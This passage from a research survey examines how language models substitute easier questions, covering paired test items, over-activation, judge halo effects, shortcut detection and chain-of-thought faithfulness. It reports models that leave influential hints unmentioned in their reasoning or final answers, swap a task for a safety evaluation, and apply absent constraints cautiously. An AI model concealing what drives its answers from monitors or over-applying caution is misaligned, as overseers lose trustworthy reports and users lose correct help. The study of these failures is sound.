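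Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this suspicion on seven models that anyone can download. With such models, researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. They scored each question by

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and roughly flat.

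| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which the model would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance much as the score for the coffee shop did. The two curves correlated at 0.80 or more, and did so again when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. The need to bring the car lowered the curve but did not flatten it. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered the score by 2.9 on average, which divides the odds of walking by about 18 (e^2.9). But at 10 metres the odds still favoured walking by about 134 to 1 (e^4.9).

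GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly, but its curve has the same shape as the other models' curves. It preferred walking only weakly, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a similar shift towards driving was enough to produce the correct answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences these models' decisions but does not determine them.

The shift is less constant than this summary suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the two curves are 8.8 apart at 10 metres but only 4.9 apart on average, and a correlation doesn't measure such differences. A model whose curve slopes but stays below zero gives good advice at every distance. The slope in GPT-OSS-120B shows that an irrelevant distance still influences the answer, but that influence alone is not an error. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, so the results are more like people's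 first answers under a deadline than their considered ones.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models, this time letting them answer freely. It includes other unstated constraints, such as a shop that is closed or a service that a cheap provider doesn't offer. The models' average accuracy on the conflict items was 84.2 percent. They averaged 61.5 percent on items where some object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, and between 82 and 93 percent on the other types. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 84.3 percent as the cue became less tempting.

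Eleven of the 14 models did worse on the control items, where the constraint no longer applied and the easy answer was right. This suggests that some of their correct answers on conflict items came from a general tendency to choose the cautious option. But the control items were poor matches for the conflict items. The two differed by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs met the researchers' later standard for close matching.

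### Selectivity and over-activation

Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed the answer. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing between two options.

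Call the answer that the constraint requires, such as "drive", the constrained answer. Let p_A be the probability that a model gives it when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it gives it after the edit has removed the constraint. The model's selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always responds correctly to the constraint has an S of 1. A model that ignores the constraint has an S of 0, even if it always answers "drive" and so gets every conflict item right. Giving the constrained answer when the constraint is absent is called over-activation. For example, a model might recommend driving 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash.

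A model's accuracy over both kinds of item is (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2, which equals (1 + S)/2. Its accuracy on conflict items alone is p_A, which exceeds the overall figure by

½ × (p_R − (1 − p_A)).

Testing only on conflict items therefore overstates a model's performance whenever the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did.

| | p_A | p_R | S | Accuracy over both |
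|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| A model that always gives the constrained answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% |

(Li and colleagues calculated S from unrounded figures, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the first two columns.)

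On conflict items alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than the human raters, and GPT-5.4 scores four or five points lower than them. Including the control items changes both comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually gave the constrained answer to both versions, so it drops from first to fourth among the ten models. GPT-5.4 gave the constrained answer to both versions in 29 pairs and missed the constraint in another eight. Its accuracy on conflict items is 11 points higher than its overall accuracy, compared with a difference of about 3 points for the raters.

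The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and the raters could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the model's selectivity runs from 0.74 to 0.89. The interval for GPT-5.4, from 0.52 to 0.70, is well below the raters' score. The raters' score is somewhat too high, because the same ratings determined which pairs went into the benchmark.

Over-activation counts as an error, even though someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, because the researchers excluded pairs in which both actions seemed acceptable to the raters. It also matters for interpreting answers to the viral question. A model trained on discussions of that question may have learned to answer "drive" to questions about walking or driving, much as ChatGPT seemed to learn the answer to the Linda problem without learning the conjunction rule. The control items would reveal this, because such a model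 would answer "drive" to them too.

Some models still failed the original kind of question, in which an object had to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Over-activation was about equally common for every type of constraint.

These results are for models as they were in July 2026, at their default settings, and later models may do better. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The tasks include numbers that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to carry on in 54.8 percent of cases. This figure is little guide to how often such failures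 happen, because Wu and colleagues selected tasks that a strong model had failed. They also report no matched set of possible tasks, so a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect score.

Their follow-up is more informative about the cause. Models could often supply the relevant facts when asked for them without the misleading task. They also sometimes noticed the problem during the task. GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible but completed it anyway in 44 percent of cases, which is a different failure from not noticing.

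### Prompts and graders that pass half the test

Testing remedies also requires paired items. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right with no extra instructions, but it was right 85 percent of the time with a prompt that made it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Having to state the goal may well have brought up the need for the car, but Jo tested only a question to which the answer is "drive", so the prompt may instead have simply made the model favour driving. The benefit may also be fragile. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of prompt worked every time by itself, but when it was placed inside two longer prompts of the sort that commercial products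 use, it worked 0 percent of the time in one and 30 percent in the other.

Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models using the CORE-100 pairs. They told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1 by 0.04, from an already high 0.84. Six of the twelve estimated changes in selectivity were negative.

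A fourth prompt was an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the conflict items but raised over-activation by 0.31, which cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Testing only the conflict items would have missed most of the prompt's effect.

These results don't refute Jo's, since the four models did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the four also had little room to improve on conflict items, and the researchers tried only one wording of each prompt. But there was plenty of room to reduce over-activation, and the prompts mostly didn't reduce it.

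The same mistake can affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the constraint, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers to control items as wrong, because it enforced a constraint that no longer applied. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

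### Asking the easier question separately

Paired items can show that a model doesn't respond to something it should. A heuristic elicitation design tests what it responds to instead. Suppose a developer suspects that a model meant to rate answers for accuracy is really rating how confident they sound. The developer picks six medical answers that doctors have ranked for accuracy, in which the less accurate ones mostly sound more confident. The model ranks the answers for accuracy and, in separate runs, for confidence.

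| Answer | Accuracy, ranked by doctors | Confidence, ranked by the model | Accuracy, ranked by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation between two columns is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. The model's accuracy ranking correlates with its confidence ranking at 0.94 and with the doctors' ranking at −0.66. The test works only because accuracy and confidence lead to different rankings, as base rates and resemblance did for Tom W.

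This design suits models better than people in one way: a model that starts each run afresh can answer both questions without one answer influencing the other, so researchers don't have to compare the averages of separate groups. The developer should still repeat each question several times, because answers vary between runs, which lowers the correlation.

Li and Rui (2024) ran an experiment of this type on five models in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They described a student called Adam to resemble a student of agricultural and veterinary science, the least common of three fields. They then asked the models, in separate questions, how common each field was, how similar Adam was to its students, and how likely he was to be studying it. The table shows GPT-4o's average answers when it considered one field at a time.

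| Field | Share of students | Similarity (0 to 1) | Probability that Adam studies it | Probability implied by the model's other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 2% | 0.87 | 44% | 2% |
| Computer science | 13% | 0.68 | 19% | 18% |
| Business administration | 17% | 0.29 | 10% | 21% |

The probabilities follow similarity and run exactly opposite to the base rates. For the last column, the model also estimated how likely the description would be for a student in each field and for a student outside it. For agricultural and veterinary science it answered 0.81 and 0.75, so by Bayes' rule the probability should have been

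(0.02 × 0.81)/(0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.75) ≈ 2 percent.

This column is less trustworthy than the others. GPT-4o put the likelihood of the description at 0.75 for students outside agricultural and veterinary science, but at 0.44 for computer scientists and 0.20 for business students. These numbers are consistent only if students in the remaining fields match the description very well. The description may have been good evidence for agricultural and veterinary science. But to justify an answer of 44 percent, it would have to be about 39 times as likely to fit a student in that field as any other student, and there is no sign that GPT-4o treated it as that informative.

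Across the five models, probability had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.94 with similarity, and between −0.84 and −0.90 with the base rates. These figures are less impressive than they look because each comes from 12 data points, which Li and Rui obtained by asking about the same three fields singly, in pairs and all together. The experiment used one description and three fields, which makes it much smaller than the Tom W. study, which had nine fields. The models also date from August 2024 or earlier. The method looks promising, but it has not yet had a proper test on current models with dozens of descriptions.

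A second experiment by Li and Rui doesn't depend on knowing how informative a description is. Like the engineers-and-lawyers study, it varied the base rates and kept the description the same. The models read about Jason, who came from a group in which either 75 or 25 percent were computer science professors and the rest were humanities professors. The odds that he is a computer scientist should be nine times as high in the first case. With a description that suggested a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 78 and 74 percent, which makes the odds only 1.25 times as high. With an uncharacteristic description, it answered 75 and 25 percent, which is exactly right and better than people did with the sketch of Dick.

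When Li and Rui changed one word of the question, asking GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, its answers became 95 and 67 percent, which give a ratio close to nine. The model could therefore use the base rates, which the question supplied, so its first answers look like substitution rather than ignorance. In the question about Adam, where the model had to recall the base rates, increasingly explicit instructions to use Bayes' rule made little difference, and its answers still correlated with similarity at 0.87 after the most explicit one.

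### One impression behind several ratings

A high correlation between two ratings doesn't show which one depends on the other. A model might judge confidence by accuracy, or base both on a general impression of the answer. Psychologists call the second possibility a halo effect, and there is a lot of evidence of it in models that grade text. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that models' scores for different qualities correlate more strongly with each other than people's scores do. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style all closely followed one underlying factor, though correctness also partly followed a second. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between the factors behind most of the criteria that model judges were supposed to score separately.

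These correlations aren't evidence of substitution by themselves, because better answers are often more complete and better written. An elicitation design requires answers on which the qualities diverge, and the researchers hadn't chosen such answers. Asking for several scores at once can also inflate the correlations, so separate runs are as important for models as separate groups are for people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the halo effect in essay grading fell by half when a model scored each quality in a separate call. Sunkavalli also found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained human graders.

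A researcher can find out which rating depends on the other by changing the suspected cue and the target one at a time. If adding confident phrases to an answer raises its accuracy score, but correcting its facts hardly changes its confidence score, confidence is influencing judgements of accuracy and not the reverse.

### Systems that see only part of the input

Another way to measure an easier task is to build a system that can do only that task. In natural language inference, judging whether the second sentence follows from the first requires reading both. But McCoy and colleagues cite two 2018 studies in which models given only the second sentence did far better than chance on standard datasets. Such models, called partial-input baselines, succeed because crowdworkers have habits when writing the sentences, such as using "not" when they have to write a contradiction.

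A partial-input baseline resembles the group that judged Tom W.'s similarity, since it answers a question that doesn't require the information needed for the target question. But it tests the dataset, not the model. If the baseline does well, a model could have taken the shortcut but may not have. If it does badly, the model could still use a shortcut that needs the whole input, such as word matching.

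Researchers learn more by comparing the two systems question by question. Suppose the full model is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and the baseline on 60 percent. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent, of the questions. If they agree on 75 percent, the full model probably relies on something also available to the baseline. Some questions may be hard for both, so when there are more than two options, researchers should also check whether the two systems give the same wrong answers.

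*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that judge solutions to maths problems. Simple features of the text, such as which parts of speech it contains, were enough to predict 70 to 75 percent of the judges' verdicts. Parts of speech don't make a solution correct, so the judges may have been responding to something other than correctness. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges gave their most common verdict. If a judge approves 70 percent of solutions, guessing "approved" every time predicts 70 percent of its verdicts. The features might also correlate with real quality, because stronger models write in a different style and make fewer mistakes.

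### Finding the stand-in

All these tests depend on someone guessing what to test for. Li and colleagues had to think of the constraint a model might miss, and Li and Rui had to think of similarity.

Changing parts of a question and comparing the answers can suggest which parts a model relies on. When Li and colleagues hid or changed the distance to the car wash, all seven models moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of the difference depended on the replacement, however. In Qwen3.5-27B, the distance mattered 1.2 times as much as the purpose when the researchers substituted vaguer phrases, and 9.2 times as much when they used contradictory ones.

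A researcher could also ask a model many easier questions and see which answers best predict its answers to the target question, but some may match by luck. For six items, an unrelated ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of correlating at 0.94 or more with the target ranking. If the researcher tries 20 unrelated questions, the chance that at least one correlates that strongly is 1 − (119/120)²⁰, or about 15 percent. The researcher therefore needs to test the best predictor again on new items.

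*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers and includes such a test. First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that checks whether a text has it, such as a negation in the second sentence. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the training data and in another part held back for checking.

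The program then tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern. It takes examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, which are in effect conflict items, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops enough, the pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut.

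On MNLI, the search found ten patterns, including three versions of word matching. The tests confirmed nine in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training. One of the ten was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction label tenfold in the training data, so a researcher who looked only at that data would have called it a shortcut, but neither model depended on it.

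Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a negative check on film reviews, where words of approval or disapproval predict a review's label because they carry its meaning. The program tested 13 such patterns on BERT and confirmed none as shortcuts. On online comments, where classifiers often treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of abuse, the program found six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. A simpler search for individual predictive words found only insults.

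Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier researchers had identified their shortcuts, so the MNLI result could be checked against known answers. But the language model that proposed the patterns had probably been trained on papers about those same shortcuts. The results on less-studied data are therefore better evidence than the MNLI result that the method can find something new.

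The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Removing a negation may also change a sentence's length or tone. If several patterns occur together, the program usually removes them all at once, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one of them.

More fundamentally, the program can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. It could detect long answers or bullet points, but not whether an answer sounds plausible, whether Adam resembles a vet, or whether a question looks like a famous riddle. For one set of instruction-following tasks, it tried 95 candidate patterns and rejected all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this could mean either that the data contained no superficial cues or that the code couldn't express them. A language model could instead propose easier questions in words, and researchers could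 test them with separate runs and new conflict items. The search would still miss any easier question that the language model didn't propose.

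## Detecting substitution from confidence, timing, explanations and internals

Answers alone can reveal a substituted task, but psychologists also study how sure people are of their answers, how long they take and what reasons they give. Researchers can collect the same kinds of evidence from a language model. They can also examine and alter its internal calculations in far more detail than psychologists can with people.

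### Confidence on conflict items

People who give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem are less confident in it than in their answer to the control item. To look for a similar drop in a language model, researchers can ask it how sure it is, or calculate the probability it gives to each possible next token. A common summary of these probabilities is their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0.29 bits when one of them has a probability of 95 percent. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains people's sense of conflict in these terms. "10 cents" and "5 cents" compete to be the next step in a person's thinking, so the entropy is high. This is a theory, not a measurement.

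Li and colleagues designed their car-wash experiment for another purpose, but it also measures how confidence differs between control and conflict items. At 10 metres, the coffee shop is the control item and the car wash is the conflict item. If walking and driving are the only options, the scores imply that Qwen3-32B gave walking a probability of 99.98 percent for the coffee shop and 99.3 percent for the car wash. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 99.0 and 93.7 percent. Like people, both models were less confident in the tempting answer on the conflict item, but they were still nearly certain of it when it was wrong. Without the control item for comparison, 99.3 percent would not look like a sign of doubt.

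Stated confidence may not fall on conflict items. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models answered causal questions, some of which resemble conflict items because their answers contradict common sense. The models were no less confident on these, and their confidence stayed at or above 60 percent on every question.

That may be because stated confidence is a poor measure in general. *CogBattery* measures how often a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. Token probabilities did better, at 0.763 for 41 models, though the researchers set the rule for including models after the fact. With a looser rule and 48 models, the figure was 0.705. Within a model, the two measures had a median correlation of only 0.16, so token probabilities are the better choice for a researcher looking for signs of conflict,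 if the developer provides them.

Confidence also depends on when researchers measure it. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, especially when they were wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process images and text answered a question, then reasoned and answered again several times. After one round, they were almost certain to repeat their answer but were no more accurate. By then the text contained their earlier answer, so a high probability of repeating it was little evidence that it was right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports the opposite change for wrong answers. Confidence was generally lower after solving than before, but the changes varied too much to distinguish one type of error from another.

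Some researchers look for signs of conflict inside the network instead. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that activity in the middle and late layers reliably distinguished conflicting from consistent inputs. But the inputs themselves differed, so the activity could differ without representing the conflict. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained one classifier to read duty-based moral judgements from a model's internal activity, and another to read consequence-based ones. When the two classifiers disagreed, the entropy of the model's choices tended to be higher (a correlation of 0.362). The researchers concede that difficult scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the higher entropy. The same objection applies to the human confidence studies. Even when a drop in confidence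 does reflect a conflict, it doesn't show which easier question the person or model answered.

### Answers with and without reasoning

The machine counterpart of the two-response method is to compare a model's immediate answer with its answer after written reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, made this comparison using arguments where the suspected heuristic attribute, the truth of the conclusion, is easy to identify. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid. A model that judges whether the conclusion is true, instead of whether it follows, will call this argument invalid. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B was right.

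| Argument | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage when truth and validity point to the same answer. Without reasoning it was

½ × ((100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)) ≈ 35 points,

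and with reasoning it was about 10. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 points to 1. This is what Kahneman's account of effortful correction would predict. (Researchers had reported content effects in earlier models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), along with some human-like patterns in the models' confidence.)

Reasoning doesn't help with every bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to elicit one of six biases. The study measured bias as how far a model's answer moved between the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning models' answers moved 0.031 further than those of comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. Telling models to restate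 the numbers in the question reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it, but five items are too few to be conclusive.

The models' reasoning covered only a narrow range of lengths. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 reasoning tokens whether Kraishan allowed it 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The tasks also differed from Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms, which a model can check step by step. There is no comparable procedure for deciding how much to invest in a project. Anchoring also isn't attribute substitution by Kahneman and Frederick's definition, so these results don't contradict the results on syllogisms.

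Sometimes the substitution happens during the reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* includes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the pair of rabbits is permanently infertile. The model without reasoning answered correctly that the population stays constant. The reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Researchers therefore can't assume that the first answer is always the substituted one.

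### When the answer becomes available

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how reliance on easy cues changes during reasoning. In one of its problems, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has. The answer is 9, and the statement about Judy's mother is irrelevant but shares a name with the question. When the researchers added a sentence of this kind to ordinary school maths problems, GPT-4 used it in 35.5 percent of them, compared with 21.1 percent for other irrelevant sentences.

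They then gave four models the correct beginning of a five-step solution and recorded whether each model's next step used the relevant sentence or a distractor. Models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, most clearly PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on easy cues until they are close to the answer. But since every solution had five steps, models further from the answer were also nearer the beginning. The experiment therefore can't distinguish limited planning from a tendency to start with an easy cue.

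*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer was usually wrong too. This may be partly because hard questions cause both errors.

Other researchers try to find the answer before the model writes it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, to see which token would rank first there. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the model had to work out that a question was about Australia. By layer 27 of 34, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning.

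In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model predict the answer from the text so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the second model could identify the answer only much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the easier questions and 30 percent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

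Difficulty may also explain a result that seems to conflict with these. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. Of the problems it eventually solved, it answered fewer than 4 percent correctly after one step. Its accuracy was 14 percent after two steps, 27 percent after three and 56 percent when it finished reasoning.

An answer that appears early in a model's internal activity may not affect the outcome, so some researchers alter that activity and see what changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often predict whether a model would call an external tool from its activity before it wrote anything. They reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, by pushing the activity in the opposite direction, a method called steering. The model's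 written reasoning then often justified the new decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering models towards wrong answers produced reasoning with false premises, conclusions that didn't follow, or both.

These studies did not use conflict items, so they show when an answer becomes available but not whether it answers an easier question than the one asked. A model may produce "Canberra" early because the question is easy for it. An early preference for the tempting answer on conflict items would be evidence of substitution, whether or not later processing corrects it.

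Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, come closer to such a test. They had Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and decide whether each patient had any of 16 diseases. Changing one word indicating the patient's gender reversed between 9.7 and 53.5 percent of the answers, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers then used the logit lens to follow the model's preference for "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. When early and late layers disagreed, the traces of right and wrong predictions were indistinguishable. If easy cues dominated the early layers and better evidence the later ones, a change of preference should have been a sign that the answer was right.

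The number of tokens a reasoning model writes is a counterpart to human response time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which token counts and human response times correlated at between 0.34 and 0.89 on seven kinds of task, and warns that this doesn't imply a shared process. Longer questions take more time to read, but in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B remained after the researchers accounted for question length. However, in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the reasoning length of small networks trained on search problems was only loosely related to the problems' complexity. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, models wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one. Reasoning length is therefore a weak sign of substitution, as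 response times are in people.

### What written reasoning leaves out

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that position had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by citing a cause that seems plausible, which is sometimes the real one.

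Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the same logic to language models in 2023. They added a misleading cue to a question, such as an expert's supposed answer, and found that it changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models without extended reasoning rarely mentioned such cues.

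Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five types of text hint. Young then used two methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched the reasoning for telltale words and, if it found none, had a panel of models judge it.

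| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
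| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The word search and Claude differ most on the professor hint, probably because models usually mentioned the professor but gave other grounds for agreeing. The word search counted this as an acknowledgement, but Claude often did not. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate at which models disclose their reasons therefore varies with how it is measured.

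Some of the unacknowledged cases may not be failures, because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint when its prompt changes. If this led to the hinted answer in 2 percent of the 5,976 runs with each hint, about 120 switches per hint would have nothing to do with the hint. That would be 18 percent of the switches for the claim about an earlier answer, but 4 percent of those for the stolen answer key. This would partly explain why the weakest hint appears to be acknowledged least often.

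Users often see only a model's final answer, which is less informative than its reasoning. In a rougher count based on words alone, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in models given information that contradicted what they learned in training. Only about a third of responses flagged the contradiction, and several models mentioned it in their reasoning but not in their answer.

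A model that doesn't mention a problem may still be able to identify it. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), researchers told models to adopt two incompatible personas. Half of the models' ordinary answers didn't mention any tension. But when the researchers asked whether the personas were compatible, 96 percent of responses raised the conflict in some form. The question may suggest that something is wrong, so a fair test should also ask about compatible personas. Still, the result differs from the stocking study, in which people denied the influence even when asked about it.

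Researchers can also plant a reason in a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln", which changed the models' answers. Three models disclosed extreme planted reasons in 1.0, 5.1 and 17.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones, in 35.3 percent of cases compared with 5.1 percent.

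Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, so the written steps had contributed to it. They also generated many explanations for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90 percent for one small model, but below 50 percent for two others. Extra explanations made little difference when the hints were less conspicuous.

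The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation has the same probability q of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶,

which reaches 90 percent when q is only about 13 percent. Someone who reads a single explanation would therefore usually miss the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this doesn't make the rest of the explanation false, but a person checking for substitution needs to know about the part it omits.

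A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has substituted one task for another, if the reader knows the original question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which a model had to represent source material faithfully but evaluated its safety instead. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the instruction couldn't have noticed the substitution. A monitor should therefore compare the question the reasoning addresses with the one the user asked. Tests with hints can't replace this comparison, because they measure only whether a model mentions a cue the researchers added.

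### Locating a shortcut inside a network

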